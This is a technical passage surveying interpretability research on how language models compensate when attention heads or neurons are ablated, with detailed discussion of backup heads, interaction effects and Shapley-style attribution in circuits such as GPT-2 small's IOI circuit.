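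Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream usually makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number when it normalizes the stream, which enlarges what remains. Suppose the logit was 10, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor falls by 2%. The logit then drops by only about 0.31 instead of 0.5, so rescaling offsets almost 40% of the loss.

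Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. How often the scale falls depends on the type of ablation. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scale fell 91% of the time under resampling and every time under zero ablation. Rescaling requires no backup unit, so incomplete damage after an ablation is not by itself evidence that one exists.

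Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to neurons that normally erase some of a head's output and stop when the head is missing. Only a few neurons do this on any one prompt, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

### Conditional co-ablation

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July 2026, searches for backups by measuring each unit's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set of units. Let $z_\varnothing$ be the intact model's logits, and let a subscript list the units that have been ablated. For a primary set $\mathcal S$ and a candidate unit $u$, the two effects are

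$$\delta_u = z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta_{u\mid\mathcal S} = z_{\mathcal S} - z_{\mathcal S\cup\{u\}},$$

and the score is the growth in size from one to the other:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \mathcal E(\delta_{u\mid\mathcal S}) - \mathcal E(\delta_u).$$

The size $\mathcal E$ is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability under the intact model, averaged over prompts. A change to a likely token therefore counts for much more than a change to an unlikely one. The subtraction excludes units that matter equally in both conditions, because they are not backups.

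The method needs this second condition because an idle backup can look exactly like an irrelevant unit in the intact model. To prove this, the researchers construct a model whose logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \bigl[q + (1-q)\,b\bigr]\,w.$$

Here $q$ is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing, $b$ is the backup's activation, and $w$ is the contribution the behaviour needs. Suppose $b$ is normally 1, and that an irrelevant unit $n$, which does not appear in the formula, also has an activation of 1.

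While the primary set is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever $b$ is. Ablating $b$ therefore changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is $(1-q)w = 0$. Unit $n$ also has zero ablation effect and zero gradient. No score that uses only a unit's own activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish the two. Once the primary set is removed, the bracket equals $b$. Ablating the backup then removes $w$, while ablating $n$ still does nothing. The increase in a unit's effect reflects all its interactions with the removed set.

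The proof doesn't cover some ways of examining an intact model, such as looking at the unit's weights, where it attends, or whether it is active at the same time as the primary units. Some of these work well in practice.

### How well the method finds known backups

The researchers tested the method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set. They ranked the other 141 heads and checked where the eight published backups placed. The ROC-AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head from the 141.

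| Basis for ranking the heads | Name movers removed? | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head alone | No | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method | No | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head | Yes | 0.758 |
| Growth in the head's effect | Compares both | 0.941 |
| Activity correlated with the name movers' | No | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name | No | 0.96 |

The subtraction accounts for the rise from 0.758 to 0.941. But the last two rows show that researchers can find these heads without removing anything, if they know which relationship to look for. Attention to the correct name is useful only on this task. Researchers can use the growth score without already knowing what the backups do, but they need a primary set.

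With so few backups, ROC-AUC can also be high even when there are many errors at the top of the list. Only four of the eight highest-scoring heads were published backups. The other four are not necessarily mistakes, since Wang and colleagues chose their backups by taking the eight heads with the largest direct effects.

To check that the score didn't just reflect damage in general, the researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much removing them harmed the task and changed the output. Using these as the primary set gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The backups therefore respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

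The main test is somewhat circular because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by removing the same three name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* addresses this with a second list of five heads that attend to the correct name and have weights suited to copying it, but contribute little in the intact model. On this list, the growth score reached 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation. Three of the five heads were published backups.

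The researchers then tested whether the backups' response preserves the behaviour. They removed the name movers and froze the eight published backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they instead froze the eight heads with the highest growth scores, and by 0.27 when they froze random heads, though the random result varied widely. But it fell by 1.97 when they froze eight heads chosen for their correlation with the name movers, so the size of the drop can't be used to judge which method identifies backups best.

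Rescaling doesn't explain the result either. When the researchers froze the normalisation scale throughout the model, the backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983.

### Evidence from other tasks and models

No other model has a published list of backups, so the wider tests are less direct. The researchers compared each head's growth score with the loss from freezing that head, using four kinds of primary set in GPT-2 small. The correlation was positive in 11 of 12 cases but averaged only 0.12, so a head's growth score is a poor predictor of how much repair that head performs.

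They also tested eight models from other families on repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads together with ten heads chosen by the growth score. In every model, this did more total damage than removing the same four heads with ten random ones, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B. The ratio averaged 6.7 across model families, compared with 6.9 for a gradient method that used only the intact model.

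*Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore shows that heads with high growth scores matter once the primary heads are missing, but it doesn't show that they were idle beforehand. On these models, a researcher could have found heads whose removal does as much damage on average without using the second condition. The main evidence that the second condition is needed comes from the IOI backups.

### The case that nothing switches on

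In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu dispute the idea that backup units sit idle until others fail. They argue that the units that seem to compensate were already responding to the core, their name for the one or two neurons or heads that account for most of a behaviour. A unit that opposes the core in proportion to the core's signal will oppose it less when an ablation weakens that signal. The behaviour then survives better than expected, even though no unit has switched on.

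A counterweight is a unit that cancels part of what the core adds. Ablating the core can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup, as two toy models show. In both, the core normally adds 3 to the logit difference. In the first, the rest of the model adds nothing, and a backup adds 2 once the core falls below a quarter of its normal strength. In the second, the rest of the model adds 2, and a counterweight subtracts two thirds of whatever the core adds. Ablating the core lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2 in both models.

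| Intervention | With a backup | With a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the core | 2 | 2 |
| Halve the core's signal | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Remove only the other unit | 3 | 5 |
| Remove both | 0 | 2 |

Removing the core lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2 in both models, but the other interventions give different results. Removing a counterweight alone improves the behaviour, so the counterweight makes a difference in the intact model, and the argument against backups doesn't apply to it.

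### The dose scale

To see whether units respond in proportion, Ahmad and colleagues vary the core's signal in steps. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the fact asserted, and ask the model for a verdict. Let $a(x)$ be the core's activation on one statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. If a researcher sets the activation to $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x)+a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x')-a(x).$$

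A dose of 1 is the normal activation, 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither verdict, and −1 is the partner's activation.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0 on both. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, so the neuron signals "false" twice as strongly as it normally does on a false statement. On the false statement the dose is +2, which strengthens the correct signal. The same ablation therefore gives the two prompts very different doses, neither of which the researcher chose.

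At each dose, the researchers measure a later unit's contribution $E$ by swapping its activation for its value on the partner statement and recording how much the correct verdict's lead shrinks. They also apply the dose to the core when calculating that partner value. Their proposed law is a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The constant in the fitted line is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal. A unit with a negative slope $\gamma$ is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes it on. For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the fitted line is about $-1.79-1.16\lambda$. The neuron lowers the correct verdict's lead by 2.95 in the intact model ($\lambda=1$) but by only 1.79 when the core is neutral ($\lambda=0$).

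### How well the straight line holds

The experiment covered Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, a core of one or two neurons carried just over half the effect on the verdict. The researchers selected later neurons and other directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. Of the 81 such units that the core could influence, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero.

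The test those 68 units passed shows only that they respond to the core, so the researchers also tested whether the response follows a straight line. They fitted a line to each unit's responses at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict new measurements at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the unit's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A curve through the same three points had a misfit about one sixth as large. The response is therefore gradual and roughly straight, with a slight curve. Beyond a dose of −1 it levels off, and the line no longer fits.

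Ahmad and colleagues also predicted which units would respond most by comparing the direction the core writes with the directions each later unit reads. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82 with the size of the slope. This supports the idea that the connection already exists in the intact model, although the comparison predicted each unit's normal contribution about equally well. Changes in the normalisation scale explained at most 4.5% of the response in the neurons they checked.

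They then repeated the test on the IOI task, treating two of the three name movers as the core. Ten heads in later layers could respond, and seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, one of the two heads already known to oppose the correct name, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. No head labelled as a backup had a slope steeper than −0.13. The other opposing head, 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled head 10.7.

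### Which account fits the IOI backups

A negative slope shows only that a unit's contribution rises as the core's signal falls. This is true of a unit that opposes the behaviour, but also of a backup that takes over gradually. One of the 52 counterweights, an attention direction in Mistral, supports the correct verdict by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 when the core is neutral, so "counterweight" is a misleading name for a unit like this.

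The measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation* suggest that the eight published IOI backups support the correct name even in the intact model. Removing all eight lowered the intact model's logit difference from 2.57 to about 2.27, whereas removing counterweights that opposed the answer would have raised it. Removing only the name movers lowered it to 2.29, and removing both groups lowered it to 1.27, so the backups matter more when the name movers are missing. The premise that changing a backup changes nothing is therefore false for these backups as a group.

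The backup heads also respond gradually. When the researchers weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, the average loss from ablating one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increases are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold. This matches the shape of the response that Ahmad and colleagues describe, though an average over eight heads and many prompts could hide abrupt switches at different points.

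Reduced opposition from other heads matters at least as much as increased support from the backups. After the name movers were removed, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11, from 0.57 to 1.68. The direct contribution of the other 133 heads rose by 1.16, from −0.77 to 0.39, so as a group they stopped opposing the correct name. These 133 include the two heads known to oppose it. About half of the compensation among attention heads therefore came from heads outside the published list of backups.

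The two papers disagree about head 10.6. *Conditional Co-Ablation* presents it as a typical backup because its direct contribution tripled from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers were removed. Ahmad and colleagues, who measured the total effect, found no reliable response. The interventions also differed. Zero ablation sets the name movers' output to zero, while a dose of 0 leaves them active at a level halfway between two names. If head 10.6 responds to the absence of any name, the dose scale wouldn't reveal it.

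An experiment to settle the dispute would have to vary the strength of the name movers' whole output in small steps, as well as which name it favours, and report results separately for each head on individual prompts. A backup that switches on should show no change until the name movers are weakened past some threshold, and then its response should rise. A unit with a constant slope should respond to even the smallest reduction, and should change in the opposite direction if the researcher makes the name movers stronger than normal. Ablating the same head with the name movers intact, and again with them removed, would show whether it supports or opposes the answer.

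## Effects spread across many units

Even without backups, a behaviour can survive the removal of any one unit because many units each contribute a little. Suppose ten units each add 0.3 to the model's margin for the right answer, and everything else adds −1. The margin is then 2. Removing one unit lowers it to 1.7, and removing six lowers it to 0.2, so the model still answers correctly. Removing a seventh lowers it to −0.1, and the model answers incorrectly. These units don't interact, since each adds 0.3 however many of the others are present, so removing several lowers the margin by the sum of their separate effects.

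Ablating several units together can have a different effect from the sum of their individual effects. This happens, for example, when either of two heads can supply the answer alone, or when the answer needs both. Single-unit effects predict the result of a joint ablation only when the effects add.

Whether the effects are additive also depends on the measure. If a researcher measures whether the answer is right, removing one of the ten units has an effect of 0 and removing seven has an effect of 1. The units now seem to interact, although the network hasn't changed.

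The blocks of neurons in GPT-2 small are an example of an effect that appears only in a group. Wang and colleagues could remove any one block after the first with little harm to the IOI task, but removing all eleven together lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. This doesn't by itself show that the blocks interact. The total loss is about 4.7, so if the eleven blocks contributed equally and additively, each would account for about 0.42, too little for the loss of one to reverse the answer. Detecting an interaction would require comparing the total loss with the sum of the eleven separate losses.

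### The interaction inside a single-unit effect

Interaction also affects the scores of single units. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, published in June 2026 and revised in November, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that noising and denoising measure different quantities. Let $a$ be the clean prompt and $a'$ the corrupted one, and let $Y(a, M(a'))$ be the output on the clean prompt when unit $M$ has its activation from the corrupted prompt. Then

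$$\underbrace{Y(a,M(a)) - Y(a,M(a'))}_{\text{noising effect}} = \underbrace{Y(a',M(a)) - Y(a',M(a'))}_{\text{denoising effect}} + \text{INT}.$$

In their terms, these are the natural indirect effect and the pure indirect effect. The interaction (INT) is how much the unit's effect changes when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt instead of the corrupted one.

The residual stream makes such interactions likely, because it carries information from the prompt around every unit. Let $\delta_M$ be the difference between the unit's clean and corrupted outputs, and $\delta_B$ the difference in everything else in the stream at the point where the unit writes. Then

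$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B,$$

where $\bar H$ describes the curvature of the later computation, averaged over the combinations of the two changes. The interaction vanishes if the unit's output is the same on both prompts, if the rest of the stream is the same, or if the later layers respond to the two changes additively.

Similar prompts therefore tend to produce small interactions. For GPT-2 small, the researchers ranked all attention heads by both measures and correlated the two rankings:

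| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| IOI | The names trade places | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | The starting year | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

The last two correlations were even lower in larger models. The lowest on IOI was 0.15, in GPT-2 medium, and the lowest on greater-than was 0.10, in GPT-2 XL. In these cases, a head's importance depends heavily on which run the researcher starts from.

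Tracr compiles short, human-written programs into transformer weights, which gives researchers models whose workings they already know. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no measurable interaction for any unit in 99 of 129 such models, because each operation reads its inputs from separate directions in the residual stream. A method for finding important units could therefore do well on a benchmark of these models and still fail on a trained one.

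### Name movers and the heads before them

The IOI circuit shows what each measure misses. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names in the corrupted version, and measured effects on the logit difference:

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
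| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | +0.001 | +0.451 | +0.451 |

Head 9.9 (L9H9 in the paper) has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads but ranks only twelfth by noising. This is probably because the heads that oppose the name movers act on names that appear in the prompt. "Mary" doesn't appear in the corrupted prompt, so when a researcher restores head 9.9's clean output there, those heads can't attend to "Mary" and suppress it. "Mary" does appear in the clean prompt, and those heads suppress it less when noising removes it from head 9.9's output, which offsets much of the loss.

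The earlier heads show the reverse pattern. Restoring the clean output of head 5.5 in the corrupted run can give later heads the position of the repeated name, but that run contains neither "Mary" nor "John" for them to copy. Its denoising effect is therefore close to zero, although noising ranks it second in the whole model. Noising ranks all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, the number of heads in the published circuit. Denoising ranks only head 5.5 in the top 26, at nineteenth. Direct measures also miss these weakly acting heads.

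Choosing more similar prompts makes the two measures agree, but they can agree because both miss the same units. When the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, all four induction heads, including head 5.5, fall outside the top 26 under noising.

The averages also hide large differences between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts was larger than the size of its mean.

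### From one unit to a set

Now let $Y(S)$ be the output after a researcher ablates every unit in the set $S$, so that $Y(\varnothing)$ is the output of the intact model. For two units, the interaction is

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\{A,B\}) - Y(\varnothing).$$

This is the change in either unit's ablation effect once the other is gone. If either unit alone can produce an output of 1, the interaction is $1+1-0-1=1$. If the output needs both, it is $0+0-0-1=-1$. (The signs run the other way from those of INT, which is negative when either unit suffices.)

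Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of ablating any set $C$ is the sum of the separate effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more units:

$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(C) = \sum_{M\in C}\bigl[Y(\varnothing)-Y(\{M\})\bigr] + \sum_{T\subseteq C,\ |T|\ge 2}\text{xINT}(T).$$

For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the second sum has about 67 million terms, and measuring each head separately, even in both directions, does not reveal any individual term.

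The researchers ablated blocks of neurons in GPT-2 small, singly and in pairs, on the greater-than task. Ablating the second block lowered their measure by 0.374, and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, so each block mattered more when the other was missing. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had described the early blocks mostly as a chain, in which each relies on those before it. In a pure chain, interactions would be negative, meaning that ablating two blocks would have less effect than the sum of ablating each alone. Most pairs did have negative interactions, but the third block had positive interactions with both the second and the fourth, which suggests that it partly duplicates what they do.

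Interactions can even make a larger ablation less harmful. On the IOI task, replacing the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads with those from the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. This happened because ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated.

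GPT-2 small's usual logit difference is about 3.6, so ablating every head leaves it near zero, as one would expect if no head is bringing either name to the end of the sentence. Ablating only the circuit leaves the other 118 heads active, and together they favour the wrong name. Whether those 118 heads help with the task therefore depends on whether the circuit is working.

### Which backups respond

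The same measurements complicate the account of the backup name movers. When the researchers ablated the name movers, the effects of three of the eight published backups, 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, hardly changed (by at most 0.02). All three resemble name movers in the intact model, so they were among the most natural candidates for backups.

Other heads did respond. The effect of head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. The effect of head 10.6, on which the studies of self-repair disagree, clearly grew, from 0.18 to 0.27, though proportionally less than *Conditional Co-Ablation* found.

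The three unresponsive heads don't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, who measured each head's direct effect after mean ablation, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured total effects and took their replacements from individual corrupted prompts. A head could write the correct name more strongly while later heads cancelled the increase. But the three heads do mean that being on the published list is not enough to show that a head's loss matters more after the name movers fail.

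A positive interaction doesn't show that one unit backs up another, either. Each S-inhibition head has a positive interaction with each of the two heads that oppose the correct name, although the two kinds of head do different jobs. The opposing heads do harm only when they can find the correct name to suppress, and the S-inhibition heads help them find it. Removing head 8.6 reduces the damage done by head 10.7 from 1.25 to 0.62. The interaction is positive because harm decreases, which the formula can't distinguish from an increase in help.

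### Testing the circuit as a set

A circuit is a claim about a set of units, so researchers need tests that apply to sets. Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit for faithfulness, meaning how well it performs when they ablate everything else. They also tested it for completeness, meaning that ablating the same heads in the circuit and in the full model has similar effects, and for minimality, meaning that each head in the circuit matters once some set of the others has been ablated.

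The published circuit retains 87% of the logit difference when all the heads outside it are ablated at once, so this figure already includes every interaction among those heads. The figure also depends on what replaces the ablated heads' outputs. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the outside heads, the logit difference fell by 1.44, which would correspond to retaining about 60%.

Wang and colleagues found the largest completeness gaps, up to 3.09, by building sets one head at a time. At each step, they drew ten candidates at random and kept the one with the greatest effect. One of the sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. These heads do not all share a function, so testing one class at a time would not have found the set.

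The smaller circuit without backups or opposing heads had similarly large gaps under this search. The full circuit therefore better predicts what happens when a whole class of heads fails, but the search didn't show that it better predicts the worst cases.

The minimality results vary widely in strength. Removing head 5.5 after the other three induction heads lowers the circuit's logit difference from 2.12 to 0.97. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 pass with a drop from 0.45 to 0.41, but only after all the name movers and opposing heads have been removed. Removing head 9.6, a name mover, after the other two name movers raises the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and the head passes because the test uses the absolute change. Minimality therefore shows that a head makes some difference in some damaged version of the circuit, not that it helps the intact model.

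### Why nobody can test every set

A complete test of the IOI circuit would cover all $2^{26}$ subsets, or about 67 million. With 200 prompts per subset and separate runs for the circuit and the model, that would take about 27 billion runs. All 144 heads have about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets, too many for any computer to test. Testing every pair of heads takes only 10,296 ablations, but it would miss a function that is lost only when three heads are ablated together.

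Searches that remove one unit at a time need much less computation, but they guarantee less. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses a search that keeps removing units until every remaining one is critical. The number of tests grows with the square of the number of units. The resulting circuit is locally minimal, meaning that no single unit can be removed, but it may still contain a group that could be removed together. Suppose one unit adds 1 to the output, another subtracts 1, and the researcher accepts errors of up to 0.5. Removing either unit alone fails the test, so the search keeps both, even though removing the pair would leave the output unchanged.

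### Ablating groups

Researchers can choose a manageable number of groups instead. When effects are additive, grouping also makes small contributions easier to detect. Suppose each of 25 units adds 0.025 to the logit difference, with a standard deviation of 0.25 between prompts. With 100 prompts, each unit's effect is one standard error from zero. If the effects vary independently, the joint effect of all 25 is 0.625 with a standard error of 0.125, which is five standard errors from zero.

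The disadvantage is that helpful and harmful units in the same group can cancel. A large joint effect can also come from damage to parts that many tasks share. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, address the second problem by subtracting the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the task under study. They measure damage as a share of what happens when they ablate all the candidate units:

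$$\text{kill}(C) = \frac{Y(\varnothing)-Y(C)}{Y(\varnothing)-Y(\text{all})}.$$

By this formula, the ablation results above would give the IOI circuit a score of $4.75/3.68 = 1.29$. The researchers cap the score at 1 before subtracting, so a set gets no extra credit if ablating it does more damage than removing everything.

Group ablation can also test for a second mechanism that might replace the first. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a whole circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things in each of four models, then repeated its gradient-based search on what remained. The second search found almost nothing that could do the task. This is evidence against a compact backup circuit of the kind the search could find. The paper acknowledges that a backup spread over a much larger set of connections could still exist.

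### Testing units under changed conditions

Researchers can also measure a unit's effect after changing the state of selected other units. Conditional co-ablation removes a primary set first. *Slaying the Hydra* ablates a set of heads while holding a random selection of later heads, called witnesses, at their normal outputs so that they can't respond to the ablation. It then averages the results over many such selections.

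Using witnesses reverses the ranking of the name movers and their backups. Ablating each group without witnesses had an effect of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups. With witnesses, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60. The second pair of numbers fits the usual description of their roles better, but 1.16 measures how much the name movers contribute when other heads can't fully compensate, not how much damage removing them would do to a normally running model.

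Holding later heads fixed can also hide the effects of units that act indirectly. If a researcher froze every later head, only the direct effect would remain, and the S-inhibition heads would look almost irrelevant. Freezing random subsets reduces this problem because the name movers can still respond to the S-inhibition heads in some runs.

The researchers trained a method to learn which sets are worth testing, so that they didn't have to score every possible set. It starts with large sets, gradually makes them smaller, and ranks heads by how much including them tends to increase the effect. Across five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it found more damaging and more task-specific sets than gradient-based methods did. The researchers claim only that it did at least as well as exact patching of one head at a time. Single-head patching may therefore still be a reasonable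 first search, even though its scores can't be added up.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides a joint effect among the units that produce it. Imagine adding the units one at a time in every possible order. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it joins. With $n$ units in the set $N$, and $v(C)$ as the output when only the units in $C$ are active,

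$$\phi_i = \sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr].$$

The values always add up to the total effect, whereas the effects of single-unit ablations generally don't. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) uses these values to divide an attention head's importance among its query, key and value. With three parts, there are only eight combinations of clean and corrupted activations to test. For larger sets, researchers usually have to estimate the average from a sample of combinations.

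However, a fair division of the total doesn't show how the units work together. If two units produce an output of 1, each has a Shapley value of 0.5 whether either unit alone is enough or both are needed. But removing one unit changes nothing if either is enough, and reduces the output to 0 if both are needed.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, therefore replace the single number with three. They measure how much a unit improves the prediction in every combination of the others. The smallest improvement is its unique part. The improvement it makes alone, minus the unique part, is its redundant part. The largest improvement, minus the one it makes alone, is its synergistic part. Applied to the output of a toy pair of units, this gives:

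| How unit $A$ works with unit $B$ | Shapley value | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.3 regardless of $B$ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one suffices | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

They also prove that interaction scores for pairs can fail when three inputs act together. In their example, the output depends on whether an odd number of three inputs are 1, so predicting it requires all three inputs, and any two give no information about it. Some standard scores give every pair zero, while others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of $\pm1/4$. The proof covers this kind of example, and the researchers don't claim that such scores fail everywhere.

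For the IOI task, they tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads. Head 9.6 had a negative unique part, meaning that adding it made the prediction worse in at least one combination. This agrees with its negative noising effect in the intact model and with the rise in logit difference when Wang and colleagues removed it after the other name movers. A head that writes the correct name can therefore harm performance through its effect on later heads. One weakness of the three-part score is that it relies on the best and worst of 512 combinations for each head, and those extremes may come from damaged states unlike anything in normal use.

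### When patching and ablation disagree

Two tests can disagree about a unit even when effects simply add. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a model whose decision depends on the sign of a sum. Let unit $i$ contribute $\beta_i\alpha_i(x)$ on input $x$. Copying its activation from input $x_A$ into a run on $x_B$ changes the sum by

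$$\beta_i\,\bigl[\alpha_i(x_A)-\alpha_i(x_B)\bigr],$$

whereas deleting the unit changes it by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

The effect of patching a unit depends on the difference between its activations on the two inputs, while the effect of deleting it depends on its activation on one of them. Either of these quantities can be large when the other is small.

For example, suppose two units each contribute 1 on $x_A$ and −0.5 on $x_B$. The sums, 2 and −1, have opposite signs, so the model makes opposite decisions. Patching either unit from $x_A$ into $x_B$ raises the sum from −1 to 0.5 and reverses the decision. Deleting either unit on $x_B$ raises the sum only to −0.5, so the decision stays the same. Patching either unit is therefore enough to reverse the decision, but ablation shows neither unit to be necessary, even though the remaining unit does not compensate for the deleted one.

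Patching and zero ablation disagree because they replace the activation with different values. In this additive model, an ablation that took its replacement from $x_A$ would be the same operation as the patch. The theorem is therefore a reason not to combine the results of patching and zero ablation as if they measured the same quantity, but it doesn't show that either is wrong.

Khemais found the same disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up values by key. A marker in each query indicates whether the model should use the displayed key as it is or decode it first. Patching the output of the first block of neurons between the two kinds of query reversed the answer 85% of the time. Removing the relevant directions from the weights that feed this block left 57% of answers correct.

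In another network trained on this task, a larger ablation changed the conclusion about a unit. With one head removed, the network wrongly decoded the key on 93% of queries with undisguised keys, which it should have used as they were, but it still answered 96% of queries with disguised keys correctly. With both the head and its layer's block of neurons removed, it answered 99.7% of the undisguised queries correctly but failed to decode 98% of the disguised ones. The first ablation alone suggests that the network needs the head to read undisguised keys. The second shows that it needs the head for this only while the block of neurons is working.

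### Whether weak connections help

The examples so far have involved tens or hundreds of units, but a model also has millions of connections, most of them weak. These could make small but useful contributions, or they could be noise. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as 331 million virtual weights. Each virtual weight is the strength of the connection between two interpretable parts, such as an input token and an output token, and is computed by multiplying together the matrices that link them.

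The model can't set all its connections independently because so many pass through a stream of only 256 numbers. Some are by-products of others, and the researchers call these interference weights if they have no effect or do harm. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

The study scores each connection in two ways. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions. If $a$ lists its contributions to the logits and $p$ the predicted probabilities, effectiveness is estimated as

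$$\tfrac12\,E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\bigr].$$

A connection that raises every logit equally, or affects only words the model has already ruled out, has an effectiveness close to zero. A connection's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove it, so a harmful connection has negative helpfulness. The connection from "IN" to "utions" is large, but it is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the strongest ones from the same token.

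In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect, so about 40% were harmful on average. Many of these averages were too close to zero for their sign to be certain, even after a billion tokens of text. But the positive scores added up to about 13 times as much as the negative ones, and about 2.4% of connections would account for 90% of the total help.

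Removing many connections at once is a more direct test. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. These increases are about 0.2% and 1.4% of the trained model's 4.94 improvement in loss over random guessing. Most weak connections in this model therefore contribute very little, even as a group. But keeping only the strongest 1% damaged the model badly, so its performance still depends on many millions of connections.

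This result may not carry over to weakly acting units in larger models. The model has one layer and no normalisation, which rules out entropy neurons and long chains of attention heads like those in the IOI circuit. The study also averages over ordinary text, where a connection that is vital to a rare behaviour would barely affect the loss. The study does show that a small individual effect is weak evidence of a role in a larger, distributed mechanism unless the group also has an effect.

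### Claims about one unit and claims about a set

A large effect from changing one unit supports a claim about that unit if the claim specifies the prompts, the replacement and the state of the other units. For example, replacing head 8.6's output with its output on a sentence with unrelated names lowers GPT-2 small's logit difference by 1.21 when the other heads can respond to the change. Later tests on groups of heads may show that the effect changes under other conditions, but they can't make this result false. Tests of what a head reads and writes also concern a single unit.

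Claims about a unit's rank or share of a behaviour are less secure. Head 9.9 ranks first or twelfth depending on the direction of patching. Saying that a unit accounts for 10% of a behaviour requires either additive effects or a rule for dividing up the interactions, such as the Shapley value. If a rule is used, the percentage depends partly on the rule chosen.

Other claims apply only to the set as a whole. GPT-2 small needs its later blocks of neurons for the IOI task, but that doesn't show it needs each one. Adding an irrelevant unit to a necessary set gives another necessary set, so a researcher also has to check whether each member is needed.

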